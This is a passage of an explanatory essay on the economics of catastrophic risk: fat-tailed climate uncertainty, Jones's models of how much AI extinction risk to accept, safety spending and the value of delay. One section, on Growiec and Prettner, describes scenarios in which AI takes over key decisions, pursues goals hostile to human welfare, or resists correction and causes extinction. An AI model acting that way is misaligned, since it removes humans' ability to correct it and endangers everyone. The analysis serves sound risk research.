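Weitzman gives the 83% figure. Estimates for ordinary deaths put λ at around 100, and he thinks the value for civilisation is much higher. The floor removes the infinity, but the answer now depends on the value of λ for civilisation, which nobody can measure, even with market data or surveys.

The result also depends on how λ enters the calculation. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), Weitzman took $10 million as about 200 years of average US income and multiplied it by a one-in-20 chance of the "death of humanity", which gave a willingness to pay of ten years' income. With the same inputs, the formula above gives 91% of one year's consumption, because it treats each further sacrifice as more painful than the last. Weitzman offered his example to show how fuzzy any upper limit is.

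### Three kinds of tail

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built one of the best-known models of climate policy, replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he sorted decisions into three classes, using building codes near an earthquake fault as his example.

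Suppose engineers consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, and conclude that nobody should build within 100 metres of the fault. They then repeat the analysis with rarer earthquakes included, first those with at least a 0.1% chance, then 0.01%, and so on. Under tail irrelevance, the answer stays at about 100 metres. Under weak tail dominance, it changes a good deal but eventually settles, perhaps at 175 metres. Under strong tail dominance, it rises to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and never settles, so there is no best policy. The dismal theorem describes this last situation.

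The hypothetical technology that gains 10 units or, with 1% probability, loses 2,000 is an example of weak tail dominance. An analyst who ignores outcomes with a probability below 5% would approve it, but one who includes the 1% loss would reject it. The example has no rarer outcomes that could change the decision again.

Climate change may well belong in the same class. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes half or more of the expected welfare loss to outcomes with a probability of up to 5%, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls "extremely unlikely". Most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes, are also extremely unlikely by this definition.

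Nordhaus uses a simple model to find where weak dominance becomes strong. Near zero consumption c, let the probability density be proportional to c^k, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail, and let utility be proportional to −c^(1−γ). Multiplying the two and adding up all outcomes between a cut-off ε and 1 gives the expected loss, up to a constant:

L(ε) = ∫ c^(1+k−γ) dc, from ε to 1

The loss stays finite as ε approaches zero only if 2 + k − γ is greater than zero. When γ is 3, the loss is 1 − ε if k is 2, and 2(1/√ε − 1) if k is 0.5.

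| Lowest consumption included | Loss if k = 2 | Loss if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 18 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 198 |

In the first case, an analyst can set the cut-off at 1% of today's consumption and miss almost none of the loss. In the second, each hundredfold reduction in the cut-off multiplies the loss by about ten or eleven.

Expected marginal utility, which Weitzman uses, is finite only under a stricter condition, that 1 + k − γ is above zero. With k at 2 and γ at 3, it equals zero. The integral therefore doubles from 4.6 to 9.2 between the same two cut-offs and keeps growing, although the expected loss has settled. Weitzman's model has an even fatter tail because its power law applies to the logarithm of consumption, so any positive γ gives an infinite result.

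### Are real tails fat enough?

Nordhaus collected figures on output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 to see how bad economic disasters get. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods he examined, and by more than half in about 1%. War and turmoil in commodity prices were behind many of the worst cases. The fitted power law had an exponent of about 4.2 for all the disasters and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%.

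Nordhaus took 3 as a representative exponent and concluded that expected marginal utility would be infinite only if γ were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. But he used the estimated exponent as k, the exponent of the density. The estimate describes the chance of a fall of at least a given size, so k is one lower. With an estimate of 3, k is 2 and the threshold is γ = 3. For the largest falls, the threshold is about 2.4. Economists commonly use a γ of 2 or 3. On his data, expected marginal utility seems finite at 2 but may not be at 3.

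The data also come from countries that could trade, receive aid or send refugees abroad, and the most extreme observations are all from Liberia's collapse. A worldwide catastrophe would leave no outside economy to help, so national disasters may understate the global tail risk.

Evidence about the climate is no more decisive. Weitzman averaged the upper ends of 22 published estimates of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. He then allowed for further releases of greenhouse gases, such as from thawing soils, and estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain". Nordhaus objects that averaging the extremes of separate studies exaggerates the tail, because combining independent evidence should narrow the range. He uses 400,000 years of ice-core records to argue that each doubling would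 cause at most about 12°C of warming.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman answers that the studies use different models, so they are not repeated measurements of one quantity and need not narrow the range much. He adds that a ceiling on temperature would not put a comparable limit on the damage.

Weitzman later fitted a bell curve and a power law to the same median of 3°C of warming per doubling and the same 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The power law gives a 1.4% chance of at least 10°C, while the bell curve gives less than one in a million. If a policymaker considers the two curves equally credible, the combined probability is 0.7%, about 10,000 times the bell curve's figure. He compares this to having two advisers who disagree about whether a house needs fire insurance. The owner should lean towards buying it, because an uninsured fire would cost much more than an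 unneeded policy.

That reasoning is sound if both curves deserve serious weight. But someone can propose a fat tail for almost any danger, and Nordhaus warned that people who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety". Weitzman replied that only about half a dozen dangers are comparable to climate change, and that for some of them we know enough to assign extreme outcomes a lower probability. For example, astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids strike. Countless genetic mutations have also gone through natural selection, which gives some reason to doubt that modified crops would overrun wild plants. He thinks we have no similar record for the climate, since people have never added greenhouse gases this quickly.

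### Where to cut the tail

Unlimited disutility is a problem for cost-benefit analysis even when the probabilities are known. Nordhaus imagines that $10 trillion would deflect a killer asteroid. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay whether the chance of impact is one in ten billion or 10^(−1,000,000). Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging.

Weitzman agrees that nobody would pay an infinite amount, and by 2011 he was calling the infinity a "side show". His main concern is that any limit used to remove the infinity, such as a cap on utility or a floor under consumption, makes the result depend on where the analyst sets that limit.

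In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), MIT economist Robert Pindyck tests the effect of capping marginal utility. He finds fat tails plausible but thinks it makes little sense for marginal utility to rise without limit. In his example, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level. He compares a thin-tailed exponential distribution for T with a fat-tailed power law, both of which give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C of warming. With γ at 2 and no cap, expected marginal utility is 13 for the exponential distribution and infinite for the power law.

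Pindyck suggests that marginal utility might stop rising at the value of a statistical life, or at some multiple of it to allow for lost future generations. His formulas give the following results if it stops rising once consumption has fallen to a chosen level:

| Consumption at which marginal utility stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 17% of normal | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
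| 1% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |

In the first row, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending on prevention because it gives a 22% chance of at least 3°C of warming, compared with 16% for the fat-tailed one, and the cap limits how much the worst outcomes can add. This supports Pindyck's claim that a fat tail doesn't necessarily justify a stronger policy. The lower rows support Weitzman, since changing the cap from 1% to 0.1% raises the fat-tailed result almost fivefold.

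The last two rows correspond to 100°C and 1,000°C of warming, so they aren't realistic climate forecasts. But consumption could fall to those levels at much lower temperatures if damage rises more steeply than Pindyck assumes, and economists disagree widely about damage. Warming of 10°C reduces consumption by 91% in Pindyck's example and by 19% in Nordhaus's climate model. Weitzman points out that after two centuries of 2% annual growth, a 19% loss would leave people 44 times richer than today instead of 55 times. He contrasts this with a study in which warming of 11°C to 12°C brings potentially fatal heat to places where over half of today's population lives. He acknowledges that Nordhaus's damage formula was meant for small temperature changes.

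Neither Weitzman nor Nordhaus wanted to abandon cost-benefit analysis. Weitzman wanted analysts to publish results under several assumptions about extreme outcomes and to sound less confident. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when the method should apply. In practice, analysts can move the cut-off for extreme outcomes and check whether the recommended policy changes.

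### When a policy can change the tail

A terrible outcome matters to a choice only if the available policies differ in how likely they make it. If nothing could stop the very worst asteroids, for example, they would be irrelevant to decisions about asteroid defence. Weitzman's theorem, as Nordhaus points out, includes no policies to compare.

Other critics noticed that even if the first guaranteed unit of future consumption has infinite value, people needn't give up everything to secure it. Suppose people today could set aside a store of food that would certainly survive. Once the store was large enough to keep future consumption well above zero, adding to it would have only finite value, so the best amount to set aside would be somewhere between nothing and everything.

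In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013), the economist Antony Millner accepts this logic but doubts that anyone can guarantee such a transfer. Cutting emissions changes the odds of disaster without providing a sure reserve. He therefore lets the tail depend on the amount of abatement, a. If the density of extreme temperatures shrinks as T^(−g(a)), and consumption at high temperatures shrinks as T^(−d), the calculation gives a finite answer only if

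g(a) > 1 + d(γ − 1)

Expected welfare is finite only if γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is low enough. The limit depends on two exponents: g, which sets how fast the probability density of extreme warming falls, and d, which sets how fast consumption falls as warming increases. One theoretical model of the climate implies that g is 2. If d is also 2, a standard assumption, γ must be below 1.5. With a steeper damage estimate from Weitzman, d is about 6.7 and γ must be below 1.15. If abatement never thins the tail enough to make expected welfare finite, expected welfare is infinitely negative under every policy, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis cannot rank the policies.

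Millner also examines whether better science could remove the fat tail. A very sensitive climate takes longer to warm fully, so physics may limit how hot the planet can get by any given date. But if γ is at least 1, any positive chance of zero consumption makes welfare infinitely bad, even without a fat tail. He notes that an analyst could choose a different prior for the scale parameter s, such as an exponential one. That would thin the tail, but expected marginal utility in Weitzman's bell-curve example would still be infinite, because it grows as e^(γ²s²/2), faster than the exponential prior declines.

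Of the objections, Millner finds the one about utility convincing. If utility has a lower limit, expected utility is finite for every distribution. He adds a mathematical result that sufficiently unlikely outcomes then cannot change which policy ranks higher, and concludes that with a lower limit the theorem no longer matters for choosing policies.

This removes strong tail dominance but leaves weak tail dominance. How small a risk must be to count as "sufficiently small" depends on the size of the worst loss and on how close the policies are in value without it. For the invented technology, only a risk below the break-even point of about 0.5% would be too small to matter.

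Setting the limit for a whole society is a further problem. Millner shows that total welfare can be infinitely bad even if each person's utility is bounded, because the most risk-averse people can dominate the sum. But his example needs an unlimited range of risk aversion. Any finite group of people with bounded utilities has a bounded total, though a few very cautious members could still make the total loss very large.

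### Technologies that could cause extinction

The infinity in the dismal theorem comes from people who are alive with almost nothing to consume. Extinction is a different outcome, because nobody is left to be poor. Millner criticises climate economists for letting consumption approach zero while ignoring what happens to the population. He prefers to measure welfare as

N × (U − α)

where N is the number of people, U is their average utility and α is the level at which adding another person makes the world neither better nor worse. If N falls to zero, welfare is zero. The loss from extinction is then the value of the lives that people would otherwise have lived, which is very large but finite if the number of those lives and the value of each are finite. Some philosophers would reject that way of valuing lives.

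With a finite loss, the question for a technology such as AI is whether the extinction risk is high enough to outweigh the benefits. If success is worth G and extinction costs L, the technology breaks even at an extinction probability of

p = G/(G + L)

Suppose the benefits are worth ten years of today's consumption per person. If extinction is a loss equal to 100 years of consumption, roughly the value people put on their own lives, the break-even probability of extinction is about 9%. If the loss is 1,000 years because future generations count too, the break-even probability is 1%. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Both estimates would justify the technology if the loss is 100 years, but only the superforecasters' estimate would if it is 1,000. The economist Charles Jones, who also uses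 bounded utility, makes this comparison for AI more fully.

When the probability is uncertain, only its mean matters here, because the loss from the worst outcome is fixed. The same was true when several forecasters disagreed. In Weitzman's theorem, by contrast, not knowing the scale parameter adds ever worse outcomes to the forecast.

A precaution that cuts the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth about a tenth of a year's consumption per person if extinction costs 100 years' worth, and about a full year's if it costs 1,000. A rule that makes one company more careful but leaves the total risk unchanged has no value in this calculation, however bad extinction would be.

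## Weighing a risk of extinction against growth and longer lives

The break-even formula p = G/(G + L) works only if the benefits of AI and the loss of human life are measured on the same scale. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in an economics journal in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for much faster growth. He bases the scale on the trade-offs people already make between money and the risk of dying.

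### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's first model, a society can switch on an AI that makes consumption grow at rate g but brings a hazard h of extinction each year. It chooses only T, the number of years to leave the AI on. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors keep their higher consumption for ever. Death has a utility of zero. Starting from consumption c₀, expected utility is proportional to

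e^(−hT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

One more year of AI brings a chance h of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra unit adds the marginal utility u′(c). The society should stop when h × u(c) equals g × c × u′(c), or

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / h

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts from a value of a statistical life of about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times the average American's annual consumption of $40,000. The right side is 10% growth divided by a 1% hazard, or 10. The AI is therefore worth running until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption.

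How much consumption must grow before the value of a year of life reaches 10 depends on γ. At γ = 1, the value is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, with today's consumption set at 1. The logarithm must rise by 4, so consumption must grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years. At γ = 2, the value is 7c − 1, where c is consumption, and it reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today.

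| γ | Hazard per year | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2% | 0 | 1 | 0% |

At a hazard of 2%, the ratio g/h is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so at γ = 1, doubling the hazard changes the best policy from using the AI for 40 years to never switching it on. Jones made up both hazards for illustration.

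The model gives odd results at γ = 1 when the hazard is very low. At 0.1% a year, the society should run the AI for 940 years, accepting a 61% chance of extinction to reach more than 10⁴⁰ times today's consumption. Lower annual risk leads to greater total risk because the value of extra wealth falls too slowly, so the society keeps using the AI for longer. At γ = 2, the same hazard justifies 27 years of use and a total risk of 2.6%, which is more plausible.

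Jones also notes that poorer people should be willing to accept more risk. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and would accept any hazard below 4%. Someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years and would refuse any hazard above 0.8%. Most of the world is poorer than the average American, so by this reasoning humanity as a whole would accept more risk than the US figures imply.

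### A single decision to adopt or refuse

The first model has no growth without AI and no benefits except wealth. In the second, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI, and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. Adopting AI brings a one-off probability that everyone dies immediately. A planner adds up the discounted utility of everyone alive now and later, and should adopt AI if the risk is below

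cutoff = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

At γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so wealth can make life at most a sixth better than it is now. With Jones's discount rate of 1%, net of births, total discounted utility per person is 325 without AI and 341.7 if AI raises growth to 10%. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Even immediate, infinite consumption would raise the total only to 350 and the cutoff to 7.1%.

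| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The cutoffs are lower if growth is slower. With growth of 3.5%, the economists' median forecast under rapid AI progress, the first cutoff at γ = 2 is about 2%.

Halving mortality matters so much because Jones's planner treats a death from cancer and a death caused by AI alike. If AI brings a continuing hazard instead of a one-off risk, it could lower ordinary mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year and add a 0.5% yearly hazard of extinction without changing anyone's chance of dying. At γ = 2, growth of 10% would justify only another 0.1 percentage points of hazard, about a fifth of what the longer lives justify.

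The high cutoffs therefore depend mainly on life expectancy doubling to 200 years. Jones argues that an AI capable of producing 10% growth would surely also reduce mortality, but the size of the reduction is an assumption. The cutoffs of 2% to 5% are the relevant ones for someone who expects AI to make people rich without making them live much longer.

### Longer lives and future generations

In Jones's model, a planner who cares more about the distant future is more cautious if AI brings only wealth, but less cautious if AI also halves mortality. When Jones lowers the net discount rate from 1% to −0.45%, the wealth-only cutoff for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%.

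Jones assumes that births are a fixed share of the population. Lower mortality then makes the population grow faster forever, and a planner who hardly discounts the future gives enormous weight to the extra people. Jones argues that the assumption about births is unimportant, and gives an example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting. In that example, doubling the length of life doubles the population, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50%. This is still very high, but the drop from 91% suggests that population growth matters a good deal.

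If the Earth could support only a fixed number of people, longer lives would mean fewer births, so the planner's total would include no health benefit. With a constant population, a discount rate of 1% and γ at 2, the cutoff risk for 10% growth is 3.5%. People alive today would still want the longer lives. If they considered only themselves and discounted the future at the same rate, they would accept the original 29%. They could therefore favor a technology that an impartial planner would reject.

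The fixed birth rate also leads the model's planner to treat the certain death of 10% of the population as exactly as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies, as Jones acknowledges. Each person has the same chance of dying in both cases, and in the model a population that loses a tenth of its members stays a tenth smaller for ever, whereas real populations recover. If 8 billion people are alive and 80 billion more could live later, a disaster that kills a tenth of the living loses 800 million lives if the survivors rebuild, while a 10% chance of extinction loses 8.8 billion on average. Giving much weight to those later lives therefore implies lower cutoffs for extinction than Jones's.

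### Which risk aversion is realistic?

Jones prefers a γ of 2 or 3, in part because a γ of 1 or less would justify any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. He finds that conclusion unappealing, as will many readers, but its lack of appeal is not much evidence about γ.

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a conference discussion of Jones's work, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York points out that γ determines how fast the value of a life rises with income. If γ is 2 and a year of life is worth six years of consumption, a 10% rise in income should raise the value of a life by about 22%. Studies find a rise of 5% to 10%, which implies a γ of only 0.3 to 0.8. With γ that low, utility has no upper limit, and the tolerable risk is far higher.

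This is a serious problem for the low cutoffs, but the studies cannot settle the matter. They compare people whose incomes differ by ordinary amounts, which is weak evidence of how people would value a 55-fold increase. Growiec and Prettner, two economists who have extended Jones's work, reviewed the evidence and found that other studies of risk-taking and saving mostly put γ above 1. A government could reasonably calculate the cutoff at several values of γ, but relying on only one would be unwise.

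Consumption may also be the wrong measure. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that models based only on consumption, total utility or survival leave out much of what would make life good after advanced AI. Lashkari lists possible catastrophes in which nobody dies, such as mass unemployment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of the fulfilment people get from work. Jones's models include none of these, so they count a bad outcome as a success if people survive and grow rich.

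### Delayed and lasting risks

Jones's second model assumes a one-off risk, but AI may stay dangerous after people adopt it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) separates the risk of having a given AI model in the world, which accumulates month by month, from the risk of building a stronger one, which depends on how far capabilities advance. If the first kind of risk never ends, Jones's figures for 10% growth at γ = 2 justify a hazard of only about 0.1% a year, instead of a single risk of 4.9%.

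A lasting hazard can also be a reason to develop a technology faster. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) mentions research in which faster development can lower the total risk by bringing safety measures forward. Speed can reduce only the danger that builds up over time, because the risk of each advance is the same at any speed.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, criticise Jones's one-off assumption and set out several routes to disaster. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the most important decisions with probability p₂. With probability p₃ its goals conflict with human welfare and people die out. Even an AI with good goals may resist correction when circumstances change, with probability p₄, and cause extinction later. The total probability is

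p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, p(doom) is 19%. If they are 100%, 80%, 10% and 10%, p(doom) is 15%. But the chance of a well-behaved AI that brings explosive growth is 6% in the first case and 65% in the second. Two people with nearly the same p(doom) can therefore have good reasons to make opposite decisions.

Growiec and Prettner then ask what risk a planner should accept. In their preferred case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and growth is 30% a year after an AI takeover, compared with 1.75% without one. The planner should refuse any one-off extinction risk above 0.28%, a far stricter limit than any in Jones's table. If extinction is certain to come eventually, the planner should accept AI only if extinction comes at least 196 years after the takeover. If the hazard keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner should never accept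 AI.

These results depend heavily on how Growiec and Prettner measure consumption. Their utility function gives life no value at a minimum level of consumption, and their published cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. This is roughly the ratio that results from measuring consumption in dollars and setting the minimum at one dollar a year. With that ratio and γ = 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones's figure of six years comes from what people pay for safety, and using it in the same formulas gives very different answers.

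| Limit on what the planner accepts, γ = 1.5 | Growiec and Prettner | With a year of life worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Highest one-off risk at takeover | 0.28% | 16% |
| Earliest date for certain extinction | 196 years | 63 years |
| Highest chance of extinction after 50 years | 1.2% | 68% |

The right-hand column is not a recommendation either, because it assumes 30% growth for ever and a 3% discount rate, at which a life in 50 years' time counts for less than a quarter of one today. But it shows that the very low tolerance for risk comes from the choice of units, not from delayed extinction.

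Their results on willingness to pay are less sensitive to this choice. At γ = 1, people in the fast-growing economy would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, they would still give up 80%. Such large sacrifices are feasible because consumption that grows by 30% a year rises eightfold in seven years, so giving up 87.5% of it is equivalent to reaching the same level of consumption seven years later. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That may well be right, but these percentages can't be used to set spending in an economy that grows by 2%.

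### Safer routes to the same benefits

Jones compares AI with a world that never gets AI's benefits any other way, which favours AI, especially on health. Suppose specialised medical AI with no extinction risk would halve mortality 20 years from now but add nothing to growth. At γ = 2, the acceptable risk from a general AI that offers faster growth and longer lives immediately would fall from 29% to about 12%. A pause that made the general AI safer could lower the acceptable risk further, a possibility Jones mentions but does not model.

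The safer route may offer smaller gains. Jones points out that the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the most likely to threaten humanity. Growiec and Prettner argue that explosive growth requires an AI takeover, since slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. Their argument is plausible for growth of 30% a year but less so for 10%, and curing cancer may not require giving AI control of the government.

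The correlation affects how to read survey figures. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI becomes powerful enough to bring 10% growth, and an 80% chance that it changes little. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median extinction risk of 3% by 2100, which is below the 4.9% cutoff. But if all the danger comes from powerful AI, the risk in that scenario is 15%, about three times the cutoff. An analyst who uses the overall 3% must also multiply the gain by its 20% probability, which lowers the cutoff to about 1%. Both comparisons weigh against adoption, unless powerful AI also halves mortality.

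The correlation between AI's power and its risk changes little if people must decide once, without knowing which scenario they are in. If the 3% risk were the same whether AI turned out powerful or weak, the cutoff would still be about 1%. The correlation matters much more if people can find out the scenario before they decide. They would refuse powerful AI if a shared cause raised its risk to 15%, but accept it for the full gain if the risk stayed at 3%.

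All these calculations also assume a single planner who weighs everyone's interests. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models competing firms. Above a certain market size, the firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. A cutoff can therefore help a government decide what to permit, but it is a poor prediction of what companies will do.

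### How much to spend on safety

If AI is coming anyway, the decision is how much to pay to make it less dangerous. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers a person who divides income between consumption and safety. An extra dollar for safety costs the marginal utility of a dollar of consumption and buys a slightly better chance of living through the dangerous period. Setting the two equal gives a rule for s, the share of income to spend on safety:

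s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years, as a multiple of annual consumption. With $10 million for a life and consumption of $56,000 a year, it is about 180. As a low case, Jones takes an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

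So s is just under 1.8% of income, which for the United States is more than $500 billion a year. This counts only the interests of people alive today.

The low case is not a true minimum, because safety spending could be useless. Effectiveness also changes with the amount spent, so Jones builds a fuller model. In its main case, the risk of extinction after ten years is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. According to Jones's slides from August 2025, spending a whole year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Even with such a weak effect, the model's best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67%.

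| Change from the main case | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

In Jones's model, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk drops to zero if the ten-year risk is below about a quarter of 1%. The tournament's AI experts gave a median extinction risk of 0.02% by 2030, which would be too low to justify any spending. Their figure for 2050 was 1.1%, close to another of Jones's cases, a 1% risk 20 years away, where the best share is 10.2%. A small shift in when people expect the danger can therefore change the best amount from zero to trillions.

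To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from ranges he considered reasonable. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs and at least 1% in 65% of them, so high spending doesn't depend on one particular combination of assumptions. But the number of runs adds no evidence about the ranges themselves, such as the assumption that spending a year's GDP is equally likely to remove any share of the removable risk from none to 99%. The average also shouldn't be read as a budget, since a government must choose one amount without knowing which run describes the real world.

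### The Covid comparison

Jones supports the large numbers by comparing AI to the pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If AI is at least as dangerous, similar spending might be worthwhile. He admits few people think 4% was the ideal amount. An earlier model he built with two colleagues implied that people would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

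Lashkari calls the parallel thought-provoking but sees important differences. Covid was visibly killing people, and the cost of staying at home was clear. The danger from AI is more speculative, and so are the benefits of spending money to reduce it. He suggests climate change as another comparison, with more predictable trends and more concrete disasters, and puts US spending on reducing and preventing it at about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. But a country's climate spending reflects its politics as well as the size of the danger, so this is weak evidence that Jones's figures are too high.

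Lashkari's more damaging objection is that safety spending is hard to separate from AI development, because most proposals for reducing the danger also affect how people build AI. Total US investment in AI was only about 1% of GDP in 2025, so a country prepared to spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk by a third should first ask whether it could build less dangerous AI, or less AI. People can refuse the technology in Jones's first paper and pay to make it safer in his second, but they can't do both in either paper.

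In the slides, he makes the more modest claim that spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, is easy to justify. That figure is more useful than the paper's 15.8% because it holds under much less favourable assumptions.

### The case without future generations

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion with a method that American agencies already use. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, they argue that governments should spend far more on reducing nuclear, biological and AI risks even if future generations don't matter at all.

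Agencies estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay for safety, or by looking at purchases of bicycle helmets and smoke alarms and at the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. The US Department of Transportation's figures for 2021 ranged from $7 million to $16.5 million.

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They assess a package that includes better protective equipment, vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new germs, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in four steps:

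1. With a world population under 9 billion, each American has at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. A cut of 0.1 points in its probability therefore lowers each person's risk by about 0.055 points.
2. For 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

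About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth $517 billion to them alone. With the department's main estimate of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 points, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

The weakest input is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley claim that, across a thousand worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They consider this a modest claim but offer no measurement to support it. The package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so their cautious version leaves little room for error.

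The case for the AI part is stronger than for the whole package. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost. With the same cautious figures, that spending pays for itself if it lowers the ten-year risk of a global catastrophe by one in 65,000. For an estimated risk of 1%, that means removing about 1/650 of the risk.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments should not rely on the value of all future lives, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would reject. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve most of the same safety, because the cheapest measures do the most good. Voters who care about later generations could still pay for extras such as refuges, and $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. This political argument is sensible, but it assumes that the expensive measures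 voters would reject would add little safety.

Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk. In a scenario based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Gan assumes that a laboratory using all its computing power for safety research could halve the risk in 2.9 months. In Jones's main case, spending a whole year's GDP removes only a quarter of it. Safety research in Gan's scenario is limited by time as well as money. To keep the monthly risk below a fixed ceiling without delaying development by more than a year, the laboratory needs research to be at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

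## Waiting, learning and the cost of delay

Safety research takes time as well as money, so a society may be able to make a technology safer by adopting it later. But delay postpones the benefits, and people die in the meantime of causes that the technology might have removed. Whether delay is worthwhile depends mainly on how much people learn while they wait.

### What a test is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible decision has a hidden downside if better information is coming. A government that floods a valley for a dam cannot reverse the decision if it later learns that the valley was more valuable dry. Option value is the benefit of keeping such a choice open until people know more.

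Suppose a new technology would be useful for two periods. There is a 90% chance that it is safe and benefits society by 10 units per period. Otherwise it is dangerous, and adopting it causes a permanent loss of L units. A conclusive safety test takes one period.

Adopting now: 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × L = 18 − 0.1L

Waiting for the test: 0.9 × 10 = 9

Waiting gives up the first period's gain but removes all the danger, so it is the better choice once L exceeds 90. If L is 150, adopting now has an expected value of +3, so an analyst who considered only adopting now or rejecting the technology would approve it, even though waiting is worth 9.

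If waiting teaches nothing, society faces the same gamble one period later with half the possible gain. Waiting is then worth 9 − 0.1L, which is always 9 less than adopting now. When L is above 180, both choices have a negative expected value, and society should refuse the technology instead of postponing it.

Most real tests are somewhere in between. Suppose the test passes every safe technology but misses half of the dangerous ones. Waiting then halves both the expected loss and the expected gain, so either adopting now or refusing outright is always at least as good as waiting, and the test is worthless in this example however large L is. A test that catches 80% of dangerous technologies makes waiting the best choice for any L between 112.5 and 450. A modest improvement in a test can therefore matter more than a longer delay.

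### Learning by waiting and learning by use

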